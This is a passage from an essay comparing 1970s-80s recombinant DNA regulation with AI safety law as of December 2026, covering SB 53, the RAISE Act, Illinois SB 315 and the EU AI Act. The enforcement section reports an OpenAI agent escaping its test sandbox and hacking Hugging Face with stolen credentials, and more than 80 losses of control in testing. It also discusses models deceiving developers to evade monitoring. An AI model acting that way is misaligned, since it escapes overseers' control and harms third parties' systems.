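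*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the biotechnology company Biogen considered locating in Cambridge in 1980. Biogen at first worried about the city's rules, but neighbouring cities had not yet debated the issue, and a Biogen executive preferred Cambridge because there "the battle […] has been fought". By then the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance, and Biogen helped it write a new one, which the council passed in April 1981. The company accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees, but it resisted annual permit reviews, which could have closed a plant it had just paid for.

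Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried Somerville and Boston, which had no rules, but it met angry residents and moved to Cambridge in 1982. By 2024, communities around Boston had passed ninety local rules on recombinant DNA. Scheffler argues that the rules helped the industry by making local politics predictable. Biogen's founders also wanted to be close to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so we can't tell how much the ordinance contributed. It did not drive the industry away, and it gave companies a duty that their lawyers could explain.

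### How Congress came to pass nothing

Senator Edward Kennedy objected that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy" and "were making it in private". His bill for a commission to study such research passed the Senate in May 1976 but died in the House. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017), in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, count 14 further bills between the publication of the guidelines and the end of 1978, none of which became law. Some would have licensed laboratories and fined those that broke the rules, and one pair would have made researchers strictly liable for any injury.

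People at the time expected federal legislation instead. *Recombinant DNA Research* predicted in 1977 that it would take final shape "very soon", and Time's *Doomsday* called it "impending".

Much of the delay came from a dispute over whether federal law should preempt, or displace, state and local law. Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*, published in Harvard's student newspaper in June 1978, reported that the university wanted one national standard because of its experience in Cambridge and had lobbied hard for it. When an amendment weakened the House bill's preemption provision, Harvard withdrew its support, and a committee chairman then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Kennedy wanted cities to remain free to set stricter rules, but many influential senators disagreed with him.

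Meanwhile, scientists were becoming less worried. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had argued for tighter restrictions in 1974, wrote to the NIH in April 1977 with evidence for looser ones. That June, 137 participants in a scientific conference signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Watson campaigned against any legislation (*Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). In September 1978, Genentech announced that it had made human insulin with engineered bacteria. Spivak and colleagues suggest that such benefits may have outweighed the legislators' concerns, though they admit they are guessing.

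By 1978 Kennedy was losing interest in his own bill and asked the health secretary to consider section 361 instead. Government lawyers advised that using it might exceed the secretary's authority. The case for any statute had weakened during the long dispute over preemption.

### Three agencies and their old statutes

The NIH loosened the guidelines, and its director could now allow exceptions to the ban on releases. In 1983 the NIH approved a plan by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, to spray potato plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. The Foundation on Economic Trends, run by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued under NEPA, arguing that the NIH should have published a study of the environmental effects. A trial judge halted the experiment in 1984. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the NIH had not properly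 considered whether it needed a full environmental study.

The ruling held a funding agency to a procedural duty and did not directly affect companies that worked without NIH money. One of them, Advanced Genetic Sciences, injected similar bacteria into trees on its roof without approval, and in 1986 the EPA fined it under pesticide law.

In June 1986 the White House published its overall policy, the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology*, which concluded that existing laws were mostly adequate. They could protect the public sooner than new legislation, and genetically engineered products had so many uses that no single statute seemed suitable. The administration also wanted to avoid holding back what a White House statement that month called a future "major industrial force". A product's use, rather than how it was made, would usually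 determine which agency reviewed it.

| Product | Main agency | Main older statute |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines, medical devices and most foods | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 |
| Crops and other plants | Department of Agriculture (USDA) | Plant Pest Act, 1957 |
| Microbes used as pesticides | EPA | Federal pesticide act, 1947 |
| Many other microbes with genes from unrelated organisms | EPA | Toxic Substances Control Act, 1976 |

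Some products are regulated by more than one agency. For corn that makes its own insecticide, the USDA reviews the plant, the EPA the insecticide, and the FDA the food.

Some of the statutes suited biotechnology poorly. Fogleman (1987), in *Regulating Science*, objected that Congress had designed them for finished products, whereas much of the worry concerned research. The EPA had to treat a living microbe as a "chemical substance", and it did not finish its rules for such microbes until 1997. The USDA could regulate an engineered crop if it contained DNA from a plant pest, as most early ones did because scientists used a bacterium that causes plant tumours to carry in the new genes. In 2011 the department decided it had no authority over an engineered lawn grass made without pest DNA, even though the grass resisted a weedkiller just like crops the department did regulate.

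The USDA rewrote its rules in 2020 to deal with such problems, but a federal court in California struck down the new version in December 2024. Drug makers, by contrast, knew early what they had to show. The FDA approved Genentech's insulin, which Eli Lilly sold, in October 1982, using the safety and effectiveness standards it applied to any drug.

Congress has rarely legislated specifically on genetic engineering since then. A 2016 act requires food companies to disclose bioengineered ingredients, a procedural duty. In December 2015 Congress used a spending bill to stop the FDA from considering applications to make heritable changes to human embryos. Congress has to renew that ban with each year's funding.

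### Europe regulates the technique

European governments chose general legislation on genetic engineering, which Congress had not passed. In April 1990 the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, adopted two directives, one on the contained use of engineered microorganisms and one on the release of engineered organisms into the environment. Companies had to notify the authorities before using the technique, and needed consent for any release. The technique itself triggered the rules, so a crop genetically engineered to resist weedkiller needed approval under the release directive, while an ordinarily bred crop with the same trait did not.

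A court ruling gave Germany a particular reason to legislate. The chemical company Hoechst had built a plant near Frankfurt to make human insulin with engineered bacteria. In November 1989 a court in the state of Hesse held that the plant could not operate because no legislature had authorised the use of genetic engineering. American judges had never suggested that a company needed such a law before it could start. The German parliament passed a genetic engineering act within months, and it took effect in July 1990.

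The European duties were stricter and easier to identify, but they were slow to settle. From late 1998 to 2004 the EU approved no new engineered crops because several governments refused to cooperate, so a company could meet every written requirement and still get no decision. The EU's highest court did not decide until 2018 that newer gene-edited plants needed the same approvals.

### What biotechnology lawyers do

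The legal work that grew fastest in the United States concerned patents more than laboratory safety. Ananda Chakrabarty, a General Electric scientist who had attended Asilomar, altered a bacterium to break down several components of crude oil. In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), the Supreme Court held five to four that he could patent the organism because he had made it rather than found it in nature. Opponents had warned the Court about the dangers of genetic research, but the majority replied that refusing patents would not stop the research and that Congress should deal with the dangers.

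That December Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act, which let universities keep the rights to inventions they made with federal money, and the Patent Office issued the first patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. Stanford licensed their patents to hundreds of companies and, with the University of California, earned more than $250 million. Young biotechnology companies often had no product for a decade, so they depended on patents to attract investors. They then needed lawyers to guide a drug through the FDA.

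The treatise *Biotechnology and the Law* and the journal *Biotechnology Law Report* both date from 1982. Environmental lawyers were also interested in biotechnology. In *Biotechnology Released From the Lab*, McChesney and Adler (1983) asked whether existing statutes or a comprehensive new one would better control engineered organisms.

Most groups that organised around biotechnology represented industry or other interests rather than lawyers. Eleven companies founded the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council in 1984 to lobby the federal government. Rogers, Glass and colleagues discussed the Framework at a 1989 panel (*Enforcement of Regulations*, 1989). The panel included a lawyer who doubted that the Framework was adequate, a company's vice president for regulatory affairs, the president of the Industrial Biotechnology Association, and experts from two environmental groups. Biotechnology lawyers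 have no equivalent of the IAPP's exams for privacy professionals, and the ABA accredits no certificate in the subject. Patent lawyers had little need for one, because they could use their title even under the 1969 code that restricted other specialists.

By Aagaard's test, American biotechnology law looks like several fields. Gene patents, drug trials and engineered corn involve different tradeoffs, and under the Framework the shared technique usually doesn't affect which rules apply. Law firms that combine these matters in one "life sciences" group do so because the same clients need help with all of them, as with the chemical practice groups Aagaard describes. The case for a single field is stronger in Europe, at least for engineered crops and microbes, because legislators there made the rules depend on the technique. Whether biotechnology law is a single field therefore depends partly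 on how lawmakers chose to regulate biotechnology.

### Did self-restraint work?

At a meeting to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference, the historian Luis Campos described three rival accounts of the conference. Some people remember it as a model of responsible self-government, others as needless harm that scientists did to themselves, and others as an elitist attempt to escape regulation (Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*).

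Walters defends this approach. He estimates that caution delayed recombinant DNA research by two or three years at most. Most of its funding was federal, so researchers had good reason to follow the guidelines, and the NIH committee met in public. Companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily submitted plans for large-scale production. The committee could revise its rules as evidence arrived, though Walters admits that the 1976 guidelines lacked a clear process for this. By about 1982 the committee had handed most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. A statute written in 1977 would probably have been much harder to loosen.

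Critics answer that the scientists decided too much by themselves. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, had said so in an open letter to the meeting, but the meeting never formally discussed it. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that self-regulation protects scientists' autonomy for a while but eventually produces distrust. When the NIH proposed looser guidelines while the bills were pending, an environmental lobbyist said it wanted to soften the standards before Congress could write them into law. An NIH spokesman denied this and said the proposals were older than the legislation.

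Most of the bills came after the guidelines, which does not quite fit the claim that self-restraint removed the pressure for a statute. Spivak and colleagues think the guidelines probably prompted the bills, by showing legislators that the technology was real and that the rules left gaps. Fredrickson describes years of angry public argument after Asilomar. The pressure fell when the research began to look safer and more profitable, and the guidelines helped mainly by giving opponents of a statute something to point to.

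The lack of accidents also doesn't prove that the guidelines worked. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* turned out to be a poor carrier of disease, so careless laboratories might have done no harm either. Fredrickson thinks it is unfair to judge the meeting by what people learned afterwards, and that applies to praise as well as blame. If engineered bacteria had escaped from a company in 1979 and made people ill, historians would probably call the exemption for privately funded research an obvious mistake.

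That exemption matters most for the comparison with AI. Berg pointed out that most of the researchers of the 1970s worked in public institutions, while most AI scientists work for private companies (Quartz). Blue and Hogan (2024) object to the analogy for a different reason. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held an invitation-only conference at Asilomar in 2017 that produced principles for AI, and in 2023 it called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Blue and Hogan think the institute repeated the worst feature of the original meeting, letting experts set the terms for everyone else.

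A pause is also harder to keep when competitors carry on. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, describes the AI leaders' position as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. Harvard's biologists faced a small version of this problem in 1977, when a California team made a discovery that the Harvard biologists said they could have pursued without Cambridge's moratorium. Berg's pause held among scientists who mostly depended on public money, and the NIH could later make compliance a condition of grants. AI companies pay for most of their own research, so no comparable funder can enforce their voluntary commitments.

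## Which AI safety duties are enforceable at the end of 2026

No funder can hold AI companies to their promises the way the NIH held biologists to theirs, so legislators in three American states and the European Union have written some of the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Most of these duties are procedural. By early December 2026, the main duties in California and the EU were in force, while New York's and some of Illinois's were due to start on January 1, 2027. No company was publicly known to have paid a penalty under any of these laws.

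### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The AI industry calls its most advanced models "frontier" models, and the act defines them as those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, and only a handful of companies qualify.

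California requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*). In it, the company explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does if so, how it protects the model from theft and how it responds to accidents. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to a single incident of a listed kind that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The listed kinds include expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that no person is supervising, and a model evading its developer's control.

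When it releases a new model, the company must also publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. It may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger security. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* shows that the company must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the originals for five years.

Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours in some cases, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Developers may not stop employees from reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a danger to the public. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, these penalties apply to a company that "fails to comply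 with its own AI framework".

Publishing and reporting are procedural duties, but the duty to follow one's own framework is harder to classify. It can stop a company from releasing a model if the framework prohibits the release. But the company wrote the framework and can loosen it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stronger California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm and forbidden them to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of it. *Introducing sb53 info*, an online guide to an early draft of SB 53, pointed out that the new bill would require nothing "qualitatively new" of most developers, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had already published safety policies. The draft would have required them to follow those policies. It also required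 independent audits, which the legislature later dropped.

The computing threshold makes it easy to tell whether a model falls under the act, but it is only a rough measure of how dangerous the model is. A company that matches the best models while staying below the threshold avoids the duties. Legislators expected the definitions to become outdated, and told the state's technology department to recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

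Much about SB 53 is still unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to collect evidence for later laws. Companies design and disclose their own precautions, and the government checks what they disclose. The report lists choices that California still has to make, including how detailed a company's framework must be and how to sort incident reports. One co-author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. A lawyer can already tell a client to publish a framework, but can't yet say with much confidence how vague it may be.

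### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. The legislature's June 2025 bill prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it. She signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, as the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. The substantive duty was therefore part of New York's enacted law for about three months.

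The New York State Senate's official text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now resembles California's SB 53, with the same computing and revenue thresholds. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Most of its differences from SB 53 are small and make it slightly stricter. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject in its framework, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Under the New York act, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

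New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. The office can make rules, so it could settle some questions before anyone goes to court. It will recover its costs from the large developers. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with the office. Registration has already opened, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

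The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a company breaks its own framework. These fines apply only to large developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents. Private citizens cannot sue under the act, but it leaves their other legal rights intact. Section 230, by contrast, removed claims that people could otherwise have brought against online services.

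Illinois added the audits that California had dropped. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, and calls its audit requirement a significant step beyond the other two states. Large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The auditor checks whether a company does what the law and its own framework require, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework should pass.

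The Illinois act's disclosure and whistleblower rules apply first, in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A large developer must run an anonymous internal reporting system, give employees who use it monthly updates, and send its officers and directors a quarterly summary. The duties on frameworks and audits follow in January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also puts the first audits in 2028. Only the attorney general can enforce the penalties, which run up to $3 million per violation, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Legislators clarified who may act as an auditor and how to protect a company's secrets after Anthropic and others raised concerns.

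Illinois and California both bar their cities from regulating frontier AI, so no city in either state could now pass an ordinance for AI laboratories like the one Cambridge passed for DNA laboratories in 1977.

All three legislatures settled on disclosure requirements. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Easterbrook used a similar argument against legislating at all.

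### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers far more than frontier models, and one chapter deals with general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. All providers of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. These procedural duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

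Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes this of any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can designate others. Under Article 55, providers of these models must test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the models secure. Because the duty to mitigate is substantive, a provider that carefully documented a serious risk but did too little about it would break the EU's rule.

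The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also order the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Under the three American statutes, no official can do this on the ground that a model is dangerous. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the limit would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

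In July 2025, independent experts gave the Commission a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Signatories must define levels of risk in advance and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Each company again sets much of its own standard, but in Europe a regulator can find it too low. Parts of the duty may therefore be settled before anyone enforces it. Four months after the Commission's powers began, no fine was publicly known, which is unsurprising so soon.

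The act's other large group of duties covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, judging creditworthiness or running medical devices. These systems must meet requirements for accuracy, risk management and human oversight. The first of these duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products will apply from August 2, 2028 (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

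The amendment relaxed the act but also prohibited "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced that the ban has applied since December 2, 2026. This substantive rule is much narrower than the duty to mitigate systemic risk, and a court will find it much easier to decide whether a company has broken it.

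### The White House accord and company policies

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed a set of them called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *What's In A Name?*). The White House then set deadlines, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

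These dates fall about a year before the first audits in Illinois, so the soft law may change companies' behaviour before the statute does. But a company that hires no auditor by December 31 will have broken its promise to the president without breaking a law. The government could respond by criticising the company or giving its contracts to a rival.

Company safety policies began the same way. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies pledged to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. A typical policy names dangerous capabilities, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the company will have in place before releasing a model that has one.

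Companies have kept exceptions in their own policies. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If a framework that California makes binding includes such a clause, a company that relies on the clause has probably complied.

### How a published policy becomes enforceable

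Consumer protection law can already turn a published promise into a duty, as it did in the FTC's privacy cases. A company that says it tests every model before release, but doesn't, may be deceiving its customers. But few people read a safety framework before subscribing to a chatbot, so a regulator may struggle to show that a broken promise misled them. The people most at risk in a catastrophe may not be customers. A company can also avoid this liability by making no safety promises.

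A disclosure statute removes these obstacles. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework, and breaking that framework is a violation even if nobody read it or suffered harm. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

New York's act can make soft law binding in another way. The new office may decide that a federal law, regulation or guidance document is at least as strict as the state's rules on reporting incidents. A developer can then choose to follow the federal document instead, and failing to comply with it violates New York law, even if no federal court would enforce the document.

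These routes all depend on what the company wrote. In the first public accusation under SB 53, in February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that the company's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant these safeguards to apply only when high cyber risk came together with an ability to act independently for long periods.

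The Midas Project could not take this to court, since only the attorney general can. If he sued, a judge would first have to interpret OpenAI's own technical document, and OpenAI could argue that its reading is at least reasonable. Companies now also have a reason to write less precise frameworks, because vagueness might protect them much as the vagueness of the FTC's order protected LabMD.

### The enforcement record

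The most important case so far concerns OpenAI and relies on older law. In July 2026, one of the company's AI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. It used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

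California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in August. He subpoenaed the company on September 29, the day the White House accord was signed (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on November 16, accusing OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

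*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes a suit based on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, and mentions no claim under SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Attorney General Rob Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered subpoenas mostly with public material. Bonta wants a court to order changes to the company's practices and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI says that he has singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

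SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the hack, even though a model attacking another company sounds like the kind of event the act was written for. New York's act lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the state laws define the term almost identically, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Three of the four require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, and the hack is not reported to have caused any of these. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could disagree about whether the escape fits this definition, and no court has ruled on the question.

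The duty to follow one's own framework looks more promising for Bonta. He alleges that OpenAI ignored its own policies when it went ahead with testing, which is close to what SB 53 would let him allege directly. He could probably still bring SB 53 into the case through the Unfair Competition Law, which also covers practices that are unlawful under other statutes. The choice of law would affect the penalty, because one maximum fine under SB 53 equals 400 violations of the Unfair Competition Law at $2,500 each. But courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each customer a company misled, so penalties under the older law would not necessarily be lower.

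A lawsuit counts as enforcement only once it produces an order, a penalty or a settlement. By early December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 came into force, no penalty or separate suit under it had been publicly reported. Other states and private plaintiffs are also suing AI companies, mostly under general law and over harm to individual users.

### Federal preemption

Congress could replace all three state laws with one statute, and the White House has pressed it to do so. An early attempt to block state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill. That December, President Trump's Executive Order 14365 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told other agencies to consider withholding some federal money from states whose laws they judged onerous.

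An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself. That requires Congress, an agency using a power Congress gave it, or a court that finds a conflict with federal law or the Constitution. Companies therefore still have to obey SB 53. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (August 2026) warns that some state laws might face challenges under the order and calls the outcome unclear. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that legislators in different places are converging on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has actively opposed state rules. It cites the three enacted laws and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

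Members of Congress disagree about what a federal AI law should offer in return for overriding state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would override state laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but it would go much further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

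Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, but none of the preemption proposals had become law by early December. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) highlights five of the bills. If the Senate draft passed as described, American developers would owe a substantive duty for the first time, and the procedural duties in California, New York and Illinois might disappear. Senators faced a similar choice over recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, when disagreement about preemption helped prevent the bills from passing.

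State officials have carried on in the meantime. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes a "growing tension at the heart of U.S. AI governance" at the end of September, when Newsom had to decide which of the legislature's newest AI bills to sign. OpenAI has endorsed the three state laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". It has an obvious interest in having one set of rules, and its support makes it less likely that the largest companies will all join a legal challenge to SB 53.

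Companies have challenged other state AI laws in court. In late 2025 xAI sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, and in April 2026 it sued over Colorado's AI Act (Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*). It claims that AB 2013 violates the Constitution by compelling its speech and taking its trade secrets. A company could also use the first argument against SB 53, which requires it to publish a framework. The second would be weaker, because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets.

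None of the AI-specific duties in the table has become settled law. Only the general consumer protection law has a long record of enforcement, but no court has yet decided what it requires of a company that makes promises about AI safety.

| Duty | Kind | Enforcer and maximum penalty | Stage on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: publish a framework and model reports, report incidents within 15 days | Procedural | California attorney general, $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
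| SB 53: follow one's own framework | Substantive, but the company sets the standard | Same | In force since January 2026; one public accusation, no known penalty |
| RAISE Act: framework, 72-hour incident reports, registration | Procedural, plus following one's own framework | New York attorney general, $1 million, then $3 million | Enacted; in force from January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315: whistleblower and disclosure rules | Procedural | Illinois attorney general, up to $3 million | Enacted; in force from January 1, 2027 |
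| SB 315: framework and annual audit | Procedural, plus following one's own framework | Same | Enacted; applies from January 1, 2028 |
| EU: documentation for general-purpose models | Procedural | European Commission, €15 million or 3% of revenue | In force since August 2025; Commission can fine since August 2026 |
| EU: test models and mitigate systemic risk | Partly substantive | Same | Same; partly settled by the code of practice |
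| EU: high-risk systems | Mostly substantive | Mainly national authorities, €15 million or 3% of revenue | Enacted; postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU: ban on nudification apps | Substantive | Mainly national authorities, €35 million or 7% of revenue | In force since December 2, 2026 |
| California's Unfair Competition Law, applied to AI safety promises | Substantive | State attorney general and others, $2,500 per violation | In force for decades; suit against OpenAI pending |
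| White House accord | Soft law | None | Not binding; deadlines on December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 |
| Company safety policies | Soft law unless a statute or consumer law applies | None directly | Binding on large developers in California through SB 53 |

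## Whether specialties come before or after enforceable duties

Law firms and directories already treat AI law as a practice area, although no court has said what any of the new AI safety statutes requires. Whether this suggests that enforceable duties will follow depends on which usually comes first. The chief privacy officers whom Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed named the FTC and breach-notice laws as the outside pressures that mattered, which suggests that duties create paid work and lawyers then specialize in it. In Tarlock's history of environmental law, a few lawyers and academics deliberately built the subject and used it to win new duties. A growing supply of AI lawyers is an early sign of binding duties if that history is typical, but if the privacy officers' experience is typical, today's AI lawyers must be getting their work from something other than enforceable AI safety duties.

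### The order of events in four fields

The table counts from the first lasting duty that lawmakers wrote for each subject. It therefore leaves out general law, such as nuisance, and the 1996 ban on indecent material online, which the Supreme Court struck down. A minus sign means the casebook, association or certificate came before the duty. Biotechnology lawyers had no association of their own, so that row gives the nearest equivalents.

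| Field | First binding duty | First casebook | First association | First certification of lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 1970, NEPA | 1971 (+1 year) | 1969, Environmental Law Institute (ten days before NEPA) | New Mexico only, before 2019 |
| Internet | 1998, children's privacy act | By 2000 (+2) | 1971, Computer Law Association (−27) | None in the lists below |
| Privacy | 1970, Fair Credit Reporting Act | 1992 (+22) | 2000, forerunner of the IAPP (+30) | 2018, North Carolina (+48) |
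| Biotechnology | 1977, Cambridge ordinance | 1982, a treatise (+5) | 1984, an industry council (+7) | None in the lists below |

Environmental law fits Tarlock's account, though the dates in the table are poor evidence for it. The institute was founded ten days before Nixon signed NEPA, too late to have influenced the act. But conservationists' lawyers had already persuaded a court to impose a new duty in the Storm King case in 1965, and the lawyers at Airlie House in 1969 were planning more lawsuits.

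Most people who practise environmental law, however, arrived after the statutes. Jonathan Cannon, whose stepfather thought there was no such field, became an environmental firm's first full-time associate after Congress had created work for such firms. A field's founders are mostly not the people who later make a living from it. The two accounts disagree partly because Tarlock writes about founders, while Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed practitioners.

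Internet law fits the order of events in Tarlock's account, but apparently not the cause. The first courses date from about 1993–94, four or five years before Congress passed the children's privacy act and the copyright removal rule in October 1998. The Computer Law Association was founded 27 years before those laws, but it began with an earlier generation of computers, so its age is weak evidence. Neither the teachers nor the association seem to have brought about the duties, and well-organised copyright owners did more to secure the removal rule.

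In privacy law, the dates in the table put the duty decades before the specialty. A more closely spaced set of dates better supports the privacy officers' account. The FTC announced its first internet privacy settlement in August 1998, the first chief privacy officer started work in 1999, and privacy officers had an association by 2000. A new kind of enforcement could plausibly produce a new kind of job within two years.

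The privacy profession later influenced enforceable duties in turn. When the FTC ordered Google and Facebook to set up privacy programmes in 2011, other large companies already had privacy departments, so the regulator probably borrowed part of its standard from the profession.

The duty also came first in biotechnology, since Cambridge passed its ordinance five years before the treatise appeared. But the ordinance bound laboratories in only one city, a small market for a legal treatise. The Supreme Court's 1980 decision on patenting organisms and that year's Bayh-Dole Act gave biotechnology lawyers far more work, and neither imposed a safety duty.

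Two of the four results also reverse if the count starts from another defensible date. If the first environmental duty was the air quality law Congress passed in 1967, it came two years before the institute. If privacy law starts with data security rather than credit files, its first duty is California's 2005 requirement to keep data reasonably secure. The privacy association then came five years before the duty, and the casebook 13 years before it.

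The order in which specialties and duties appeared is therefore weak evidence for either side. Environmental law is the only field where specialists clearly won duties, and they had set out to do so. Internet and biotechnology lawyers mostly served clients who wanted contracts, patents or a defence in court, and none of that work needs a new safety duty. So the number of AI lawyers matters less for forecasting than what their clients want.

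### What the certification lists leave out

State bars publish lists of the areas in which they certify specialists, so certification should be the easiest professional marker to check. According to those lists, none of California, Arizona, Florida, Texas and North Carolina certifies specialists in environmental, internet or biotechnology law.

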